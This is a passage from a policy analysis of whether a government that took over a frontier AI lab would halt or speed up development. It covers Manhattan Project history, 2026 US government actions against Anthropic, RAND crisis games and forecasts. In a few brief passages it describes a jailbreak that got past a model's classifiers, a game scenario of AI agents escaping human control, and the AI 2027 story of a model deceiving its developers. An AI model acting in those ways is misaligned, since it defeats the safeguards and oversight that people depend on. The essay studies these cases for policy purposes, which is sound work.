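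The project's managers could cancel parts of it. They dropped the centrifuge method of separating uranium in November 1942, when the machines kept breaking, and in July 1944 they abandoned a plutonium bomb design that had already reached flight tests. In both cases they were deciding which route would lead to a bomb soonest. The committees' records show that nobody had a mandate to ask whether the project should continue. Even a body with that mandate might not have ended the project. If Roosevelt had appointed Stimson, Bush and Conant to it, they would almost certainly have voted to go on, at least while the United States was fighting Japan.

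### From two bombs to eighteen thousand

Japan's surrender was the better test of whether the state could stop the project, because there was no longer an enemy to bomb. The program did shrink for about a year. Groves closed one uranium plant in September 1945 and put part of another on standby, and more than 10,000 workers left that month. But the three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, kept making plutonium, and Los Alamos got orders to build a stockpile.

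The United States also offered to give up the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, which it put to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, with powers of inspection and punishment that no country could veto. Once the authority was working, countries would stop making bombs and destroy the ones they had. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to come before inspections and would not give up its veto, while the United States would not disarm until inspections began. Each government feared keeping its side of the bargain before the other did, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. Stimson had told Truman in June 1945 that without an agreement, the United States should produce as much bomb material as it could.

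Congress, meanwhile, was arguing about who should run the program. Many scientists opposed a first bill because they thought it would keep the Army in control. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave the work to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over at the start of 1947. Supporters of civilian control had prevailed, but the commission inherited a monopoly on atomic research and development, including the weapons.

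Three years later an official body did tell the government to hold back on the hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Oppenheimer's theorists had thought of it in 1942, and Los Alamos kept a small group working on it during the war. Jones reports that Groves backed the group largely because he knew the Germans were interested in heavy hydrogen, so part of the program's next stage began as another response to Germany.

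The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six wrote that the United States should never build such a weapon, and hoped that its restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. The same committee recommended more and better fission bombs, so its members were not opposed to all nuclear weapons. Most of the commissioners also opposed the crash program.

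Truman overruled them and announced on January 31, 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to a State Department aide's later account, he asked the three advisers who met with him whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he said there was no choice. In terms of the rule for continuing or stopping, he asked only about r, the risk from a rival. This time the fear was justified, because Soviet physicists were already working on fusion weapons. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952.

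According to declassified government figures, the American stockpile held 2 weapons at the end of 1945, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Hydrogen bombs account for only part of that growth. Officials had also found many more uses for smaller weapons, and the plants the government had built to supply those weapons were running.

In the late 1950s the United States entered another race on bad information. Belfield writes that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, but that a 1961 estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. As with Strasbourg, the correction did not end the program. The United States went on to deploy more than a thousand such missiles, and by then the Soviet Union really was building its own.

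### How far the analogy holds

The government founded the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, whereas the takeover that some people now propose would begin with officials who wanted to stop the work, and perhaps with a law requiring them to. Groves never had to resist restarting a project he had closed, so his record is weak evidence about whether officials who shut down a seized lab would keep it shut. The hydrogen bomb decision is a closer comparison, because the government had not yet decided and respected advisers urged restraint, but Truman was still choosing whether to speed up research that was already under way.

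A larger difference is that with advanced AI, the danger might come from the project itself. An atomic bomb does not set itself off or choose its own target. Once the physicists had satisfied themselves that a test would not burn up the atmosphere, the chance of losing control of the technology, c, was close to zero, and a government following the rule would continue for almost any value of r. The events of 1945 therefore do not show what Stimson would have done if his own scientists had told him that the bomb had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the United States. Critics of a takeover can answer that officials would not believe such a warning about AI, but that is a claim about how people judge an unfamiliar risk, and the Manhattan Project is not evidence for it.

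The war mattered too, and it explains the speed of the work, the unrestricted spending and the readiness to use the bomb. It cannot explain the growth from 2 weapons to 300 in five years, because most of that growth came in peacetime, when having a rival was enough to drive it.

The government was also the only customer for atomic bombs. No company sold them, and no private laboratory would have carried on if Truman had closed Los Alamos. That should have made the bomb easier to halt than AI, where a government that shut one lab would still face its competitors, their investors and many paying users. But a president would give up less by halting AI development. A president who wanted nuclear weapons had to keep the project going, while one who halted the training of more capable AI models could still use the existing ones for defense and business.

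The history is one country's experience with one weapon, in a period when that country always had an enemy, so it does not justify predicting that a state would always keep a seized project running. It does give good grounds for some narrower expectations. Officials who hold a working project are likely to find a new reason for it before the old one expires, so a takeover justified by a single stated danger could outlast that danger or turn to a different use. If the agency that runs the project also controls the intelligence about rivals, news that there is no race may reach nobody with a reason to act on it. A president who believes that a rival is close behind will probably overrule a committee that can only advise, even if the committee is unanimous and includes the country's best scientists.

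In the partial shutdown of 1945, Groves closed the plants he no longer needed but kept the best reactors, the design laboratory and the bomb material. This made it cheap to expand again when relations with Moscow worsened. A government that halted a seized AI lab but kept its weights and chips would have much the same option.

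## What has the US government done with its power over AI labs in 2026?

No government has seized a frontier lab, so nobody has seen what officials would do with one. In 2026, however, the US government used lesser powers over the labs. Its orders led Anthropic to withdraw its best models for almost three weeks. It also threatened to make Anthropic supply the military on the military's terms, and it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause a line of research. Meanwhile, some federal agencies were using the models that had alarmed the government.

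### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to voluntarily let the government test such models before release.

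Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

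Lutnick cited national security but gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). One of the rules he relied on concerns military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that he used it to restrict foreigners everywhere. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

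The order did not formally restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed online. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) that the administration must have known a total shutdown was the company's only option.

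The danger posed by the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic tested it and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The administration held that the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department's AI testing center makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government either overreacted in June or had information that it has not made public.

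Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, when he allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

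Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

- Officials would get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic staff would work alongside the government's testers.
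- The company would quickly report serious jailbreaks and share its findings on misuse before publishing them.
- It would assign staff and a significant amount of compute to joint research on AI security.
- It would work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of this required Anthropic to train fewer or weaker models. The government gained better visibility into the lab and more say over its releases, the first two stages of control that The Cairo Review described. Kessler told the committee that other labs now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path. Testing is still legally voluntary, but a lab that refuses it now has reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

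### Did the order slow development?

The June order restricted only who could use two finished models, so it did not halt Anthropic's AI development. Anthropic could still train their successors, and its American employees could use both models at work. The company's *Newsroom* page lists another new model, Claude Sonnet 5, next to the announcement of Fable 5's return. By the autumn, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

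Anthropic's foreign employees, however, could not use the company's best models from June 12 to June 26, even for research. This probably slowed some projects, since AI labs employ many researchers from abroad and rely on their own models for much of their work. But losing a tool for two weeks falls far short of a halt, and Anthropic did not mention a delay to training in either of its statements on the suspension.

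A longer ban might have slowed development, because labs pay for training out of sales and investment, and both would suffer if the government could withdraw a flagship product overnight. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, suggested that people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow the technology down. In the short run, though, a lab that cannot sell its best model could use the spare chips for training. The ban lasted eighteen days, which was too short to show which effect would be larger.

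The speed of the shutdown is more encouraging for people who want a government to be able to stop a lab. Anthropic complied within hours, although the legal basis for the order was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, noted that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, and a week later Lutnick lifted the controls. An order that would eventually lose in court can therefore stop part of a lab's business in the meantime. But Anthropic had strong reasons to cooperate, including a planned stock market listing, and it kept the rest of its business running. A lab ordered to stop all training might fight much harder.

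### The Pentagon dispute

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted limits on how the government used Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a human decision. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

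In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

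Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Hegseth made the supply-chain designation formal on March 3. On the morning of March 4, his negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

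Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic is the closest any official is known to have come to a takeover in 2026. If he had carried it out, the government would have gained some operating authority over the company and used it to remove restrictions. This supports the critics who expect a state to want more from a lab it controls. But Hegseth chose the other option and gave up a model he had told Amodei was exceptionally capable. An agency can evidently give up a useful tool when its leaders are angry enough, although in this case it could turn to other suppliers. The Pentagon later signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026).

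Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no good evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the threat to use the Defense Production Act made no sense if Hegseth really saw the company as a danger, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

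The federal appeals court in Washington was reviewing a parallel designation under a different law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, saying it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

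Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

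### The National Security Agency and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified networks and spies on other countries' networks, was using Mythos during the dispute even though it is part of the Pentagon. Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA had the preview version, which Anthropic had then given to only about 40 organizations. A presidential memorandum in June made this kind of exception official policy. It told agencies to end their contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed waivers where national security required them, Breaking Defense reported.

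There is good evidence that the NSA used Mythos to test American networks. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly in June that the NSA's director had told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an unnamed official later said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled security exercise. The two accounts differ on how alarming the result was, but in both the target was the government's own systems.

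The evidence for offensive use is weaker because it comes from anonymously sourced reporting, chiefly in the Financial Times. The newspaper reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Curry, summarizing the same report, wrote only that the agency had begun to explore offensive uses, and that it was unclear whether it had used Mythos in live operations. It is also unclear whether the engineers took part in operations. The story is plausible, since Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber work, but no official has confirmed it in any of these accounts.

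### The cryptography request

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public.

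The two companies responded on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

This request was the closest the government came in 2026 to asking for a halt, because it concerned research inside the labs. But it covered only one subject, not the training of more capable models. Even that research might have continued, since a small team could have carried on in cooperation with a government agency. Critics of a takeover predict a similar outcome on a larger scale, in which public work stops while the government continues its own version.

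The agency could also have had a good defensive reason for secrecy. If AI finds a flaw in a widely used code, engineers need time to replace the code before criminals and foreign spies learn of the flaw, and each additional researcher makes a leak more likely. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the case for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), but opposed slowing the research because other countries and labs would make the same discoveries. An agency that both breaks and protects codes would have another motive for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

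### Did the state keep for itself what it denied to others?

The June order partly fits this description. Lutnick restricted foreigners' access, so the US government could still use both models. An official said the lockdown was needed to protect the government's own systems first. When Lutnick relaxed the rules, he began with approved American companies and federal agencies, and the public had to wait. Among the early users of Mythos, American security firms kept their access during the suspension while a European agency lost it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

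However, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 too, though one of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Officials who had planned to hoard the model would presumably have protected their own spies' access. Kessler's testimony suggests a simpler explanation. His bureau sent the letter without a formal review by other agencies, so the NSA may have had no chance to object.

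The innocent explanation is that an agency defending a network has to know what an attacker with the best available model could do, and the surest way to find out is to try it. Anthropic had also given defenders a head start with Project Glasswing. If defense was the aim, the restrictions should have ended once the safeguards were better, and they did end, after eighteen days. The June order is therefore better evidence of a hurried attempt at defense than of a plan to monopolize the technology. But Hegseth's demand for Claude without limits does not fit the defensive explanation, and neither would the reported offensive use of Mythos.

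Even if officials are sincere about defense, that gives little reason to expect a takeover to end in a halt. Attackers' tools keep improving, so officials could still want the lab to keep working.

### How far these episodes can predict a takeover

The government did not hold a lab's weights or run its research in any of these cases, so it never had to choose whether to halt or accelerate that research, as it would after a seizure. Officials were also worried about hackers, foreign intelligence services and an uncooperative supplier, not about a model escaping human control. Restricting who can use a model is a sensible remedy against hackers, and the threat of hacking gives little reason to stop training. If officials did fear that a model might escape, training and internal use would be the main danger, so the fact that they left training alone in June is weak evidence of what they would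 do in that situation.

The sample is also small, and nearly all of it involves one administration and one company, which were already feuding. Some observers saw the June order as a continuation of that feud. The record may also be incomplete. The Commerce Department sends letters like Lutnick's in confidence, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. Officials could have given a lab an undisclosed order about training.

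The events of 2026 support a few modest expectations. A frightened government can take a model away from the public within hours, on disputed evidence and doubtful legal authority. It will probably restore access to selected American users before anyone else. Its agencies may also have conflicting aims. In April, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's talks with the White House were making progress (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). If one department seized a lab and stopped its work without consulting the others, departments that depended on the lab's models could start pressing for an exception the same week.

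## What do officials choose in simulated AI crises?

Researchers have used games to study how people might handle AI crises that no government has yet faced. RAND, a research institute that often works for the American government, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

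Each exercise takes two hours and needs at least ten players, who do not have to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they choose again. Rich Girven of RAND described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios around October 2025, when RAND published its first results. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

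### A loss of control

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control, spread around the world, and begun to take over factories.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a simulated AI crisis, with 50 players in all. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the results are weaker evidence about officials than the format suggests.

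The players' first choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

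After the second briefing, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in every run also thought cooperation with China was vital. But at least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy it quickly.

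### A race with China

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario. It begins with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

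Players often proposed helping the American labs with capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they also looked for ways to give the labs sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The decision rule described earlier would predict roughly this split, since the two groups disagreed about whether China or the technology was the greater danger.

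RAND has not published a count of how many players favored each option in either scenario. The closest available comparison is of how widely each option came up:

| Option | Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | Two Moonshots (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Players in all runs wanted to shut down infected machines; the report mentions no proposal to halt the training of new models | Players who stressed safety favored an understanding with China, even at the cost of some of the American lead |
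| Taking control of a lab | No proposal mentioned; some players suggested partnerships with labs for their expertise | No proposal mentioned in RAND's summary; players wanted a framework for working with the companies |
| Speeding up domestic development | At least some players in every run wanted to develop AI for cyberdefense quickly | Players often favored investment and looser energy rules |

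No player proposed seizing a lab, but this is weak evidence because neither scenario gave players much reason to do so. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents had already spread around the world, so closing the lab that made them would have done little good. In Two Moonshots, players first heard about a Chinese program, then about an American company asking for help. Neither scenario involved a lab whose unreleased model was becoming dangerous, which is when supporters of a takeover would want one.

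The players also had no careers or budgets at stake, so they didn't face many of the pressures that might keep a real project running. Real fear, which was also missing, might make officials more willing to halt it. A general who seriously expected to die might accept an economic loss that seems excessive to someone playing a game.

The games are more informative about what players want to know. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know who was responsible, which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything, and what the rogue AI was trying to do. In Two Moonshots, they wanted to check the company's claim to have reached AGI and to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Much of the expertise needed to answer these questions is in the labs.

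Similarly, officials in three European exercises had no trustworthy way to assess an AI model themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer.

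Acting against the developer also meant admitting a failure of government and accepting the consequences of moving against a strategic asset. This supports the worry that public stakes in AI companies would make a halt harder, though the scenario's designers wrote that conflict of interest into the story. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download for free, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the threat.

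In another RAND scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better surveillance for biological threats, which would help against any pandemic but would not affect AI development.

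### Racing in a longer game

The game Intelligence Rising simulates an AI race over several years. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team can take two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

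When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to delay to the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI. No team ever chose to delay over imminent safety concerns, although in at least 25 of the games most players worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

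In these games, governments that tried to take control of companies mostly did so late. China's team often nationalized its company. The American team more often formed a partnership with a company, and the company tended to keep the final say over deployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that state control, especially when combined with an international agreement, gave players their best chance of a good outcome, because it solved the problem of coordinating competing companies. They defined a good outcome as the safe development of very powerful AI, so the finding supports a well-run state project more than a halt. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and even then some teams often broke the agreement in secret.

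The rules explain part of this. An American attempt at nationalization had to pass extra tests that stood for opposition in Congress or a lawsuit from the company, so its rarity in the game is weak evidence of how rare it would be in reality. The designers also assumed that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A team that delayed in the last turn would probably have given up its chance to win, while a real government would still be there the following year. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' more inventive moves and interpreted the results. They had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory. The refusal to delay is still striking, because so many of the players knew the dangers and risked only losing a game if they delayed.

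### How likely is a government-led project?

The games do not show how likely a government is to be in charge of the leading project when such a choice arises. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy a version of that question in a three-hour workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*.

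The forecasts concern AIR-10, a level of AI that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. Faster work on chips or on engineering large training runs does not count. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams one week with it and others ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams used it.

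For a project to count as government-led, the government had to decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also had to acquire the finished model. In the terms used here, it needed both halt authority and operating authority. Participants estimated the probability that such a project would build and acquire the first AIR-10 system, assuming that someone in the United States was first to that level by the end of 2035. Their median estimates averaged 34 percent, divided as follows:

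| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs in a consortium | 14% |
| One private lab builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| One government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a private lab's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a private lab to build it | 3% |

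Nationalization and legal compulsion together account for only 7 of the 34 points. But the consortium category could also include seized labs, because it covers any project with two or more labs, whoever owns them.

The policy experts put the chance of a government-led project at 40 percent on average, and the professional forecasters put it at 28 percent. Participants were very unsure. Each gave a 90 percent interval for the probability an ideal forecaster with all the available information would give, and these intervals averaged 11 to 61 percent. Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, in which the government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the important advances in AI. The data raised some estimates slightly, but most participants' views barely changed during the workshop.

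The forecast is hard to apply to the question of a halt, mainly because it counts only projects that go on to build the system. If the government seized the leading lab and shut it down, and another American company then reached AIR-10, the forecast would count that as a private success. If instead nobody in the United States reached it by 2035, the question would not apply. The 34 percent is therefore neither the probability of a takeover nor the probability that a takeover would accelerate development. It also excludes cases where the government acquires a model after a private lab has finished it, which three participants thought more likely.

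### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail a choice between slowing down and racing ahead. By 2027, the US government has formed a close partnership with the leading American developer, the fictional OpenBrain, and has a say in its main training and deployment decisions. A committee of company leaders and government officials oversees the work. Researchers then find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, which is doing much of the company's research, has aims of its own and is deceiving them. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese project is only months behind.

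The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model at full speed, and its successors eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and returns to a design that is easier to monitor. But the government also moves computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain to protect its lead, and OpenBrain goes on to build superintelligence under the control of a small group. Nobody permanently stops the project in either ending.

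The story suggests that a committee with ambiguous evidence that its own model is dangerous, and much clearer evidence that a rival is close, might be tempted to act on the clearer evidence. That is plausible, but it depends on the story's assumptions about how strong the warning signs would be, how far behind China would be and what would follow from each choice. Someone who expects plainer warnings or a more distant rival could use the same characters to tell a story in which the committee stops the project.

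The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that an American strategy of racing for dominance would concentrate power, because leaders could claim they needed exclusive access to the models for strategic reasons. But the group considers a world without government oversight even worse, because at least one lab would very probably rush to build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

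A RAND-style exercise could test the scenario's central choice by giving it to officials who have read neither ending. The organizers could vary the strength of the warning signs and how far behind the rival is between runs, then publish the votes, to find out how much evidence of danger most players need before they stop.

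## Would a state-run project move faster or slower than private labs?

A seized project may slow down even if the government keeps it running. People who expect a takeover to speed up AI usually cite the chips and money a state can gather in one place, while those who expect a slowdown usually cite how slowly governments build software. The outcome depends heavily on whether the government merges the leading labs, which gives the project its competitors' chips, or seizes only one and leaves its competitors at work.

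### What a merger would add and take away

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a merger of this kind in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They expect pooled compute would do the most to speed the project up. Competing labs each train their own version of much the same product, while a merged project could use all their chips to train one.

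Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling compute alone would give the largest project four or five times as much and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. If the government also matched the Apollo program's peak share of national output, about $244 billion a year, they thought the project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. The chips would draw more power than New York City's average, but gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. They were less confident about the experiments that labs run before a big increase in scale, which take time however many chips a project has.

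More recent estimates point to a slightly smaller gain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together had probably under half. Merging all five would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by roughly three or four. A determined government could also requisition chips now used to select advertisements or serve cloud customers.

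A merger would also end the race among American labs, so the project would have less reason to use the extra speed that pooled compute allows. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs that take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race each other, and 69 months if a single rule sets the pace for all three to maximize their joint payoff. Each racing lab hurries because it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. But Gan's figures are for a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the model has no foreign rival, which would make a state hurry.

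Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller change. Teams inside a single project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate labs without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

Hadshar and Davidson weigh bureaucracy and lost innovation against the extra compute. Even a proposal for a project of this kind, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), concedes that a US-led partnership of governments and companies would be more bureaucratic than the market. The loss of innovation may matter more. Four labs can try four approaches, and when one works the others copy it. This happened with OpenAI's early bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single project that chose the wrong approach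 might not find out for a long time.

Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know whether a merger would speed up development or slow it down. They tentatively think it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, and that objection would apply even if the project moved at the right speed.

### A rough estimate

Suppose three labs hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of their combined compute, and the government merges them around the largest. That lab's compute rises 2.5-fold, from 40 percent of the total to all of it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the merger equals about one year of growth. If the reorganization delays work by six months, the project still gains about six months.

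This probably overstates the merger's benefit, which should be measured against how fast the leader would have grown alone. Leading labs have been adding compute faster than the chip market as a whole, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025. At that rate, a lab would reach 2.5 times its current compute in eight months without a merger, which reduces the net gain to two months.

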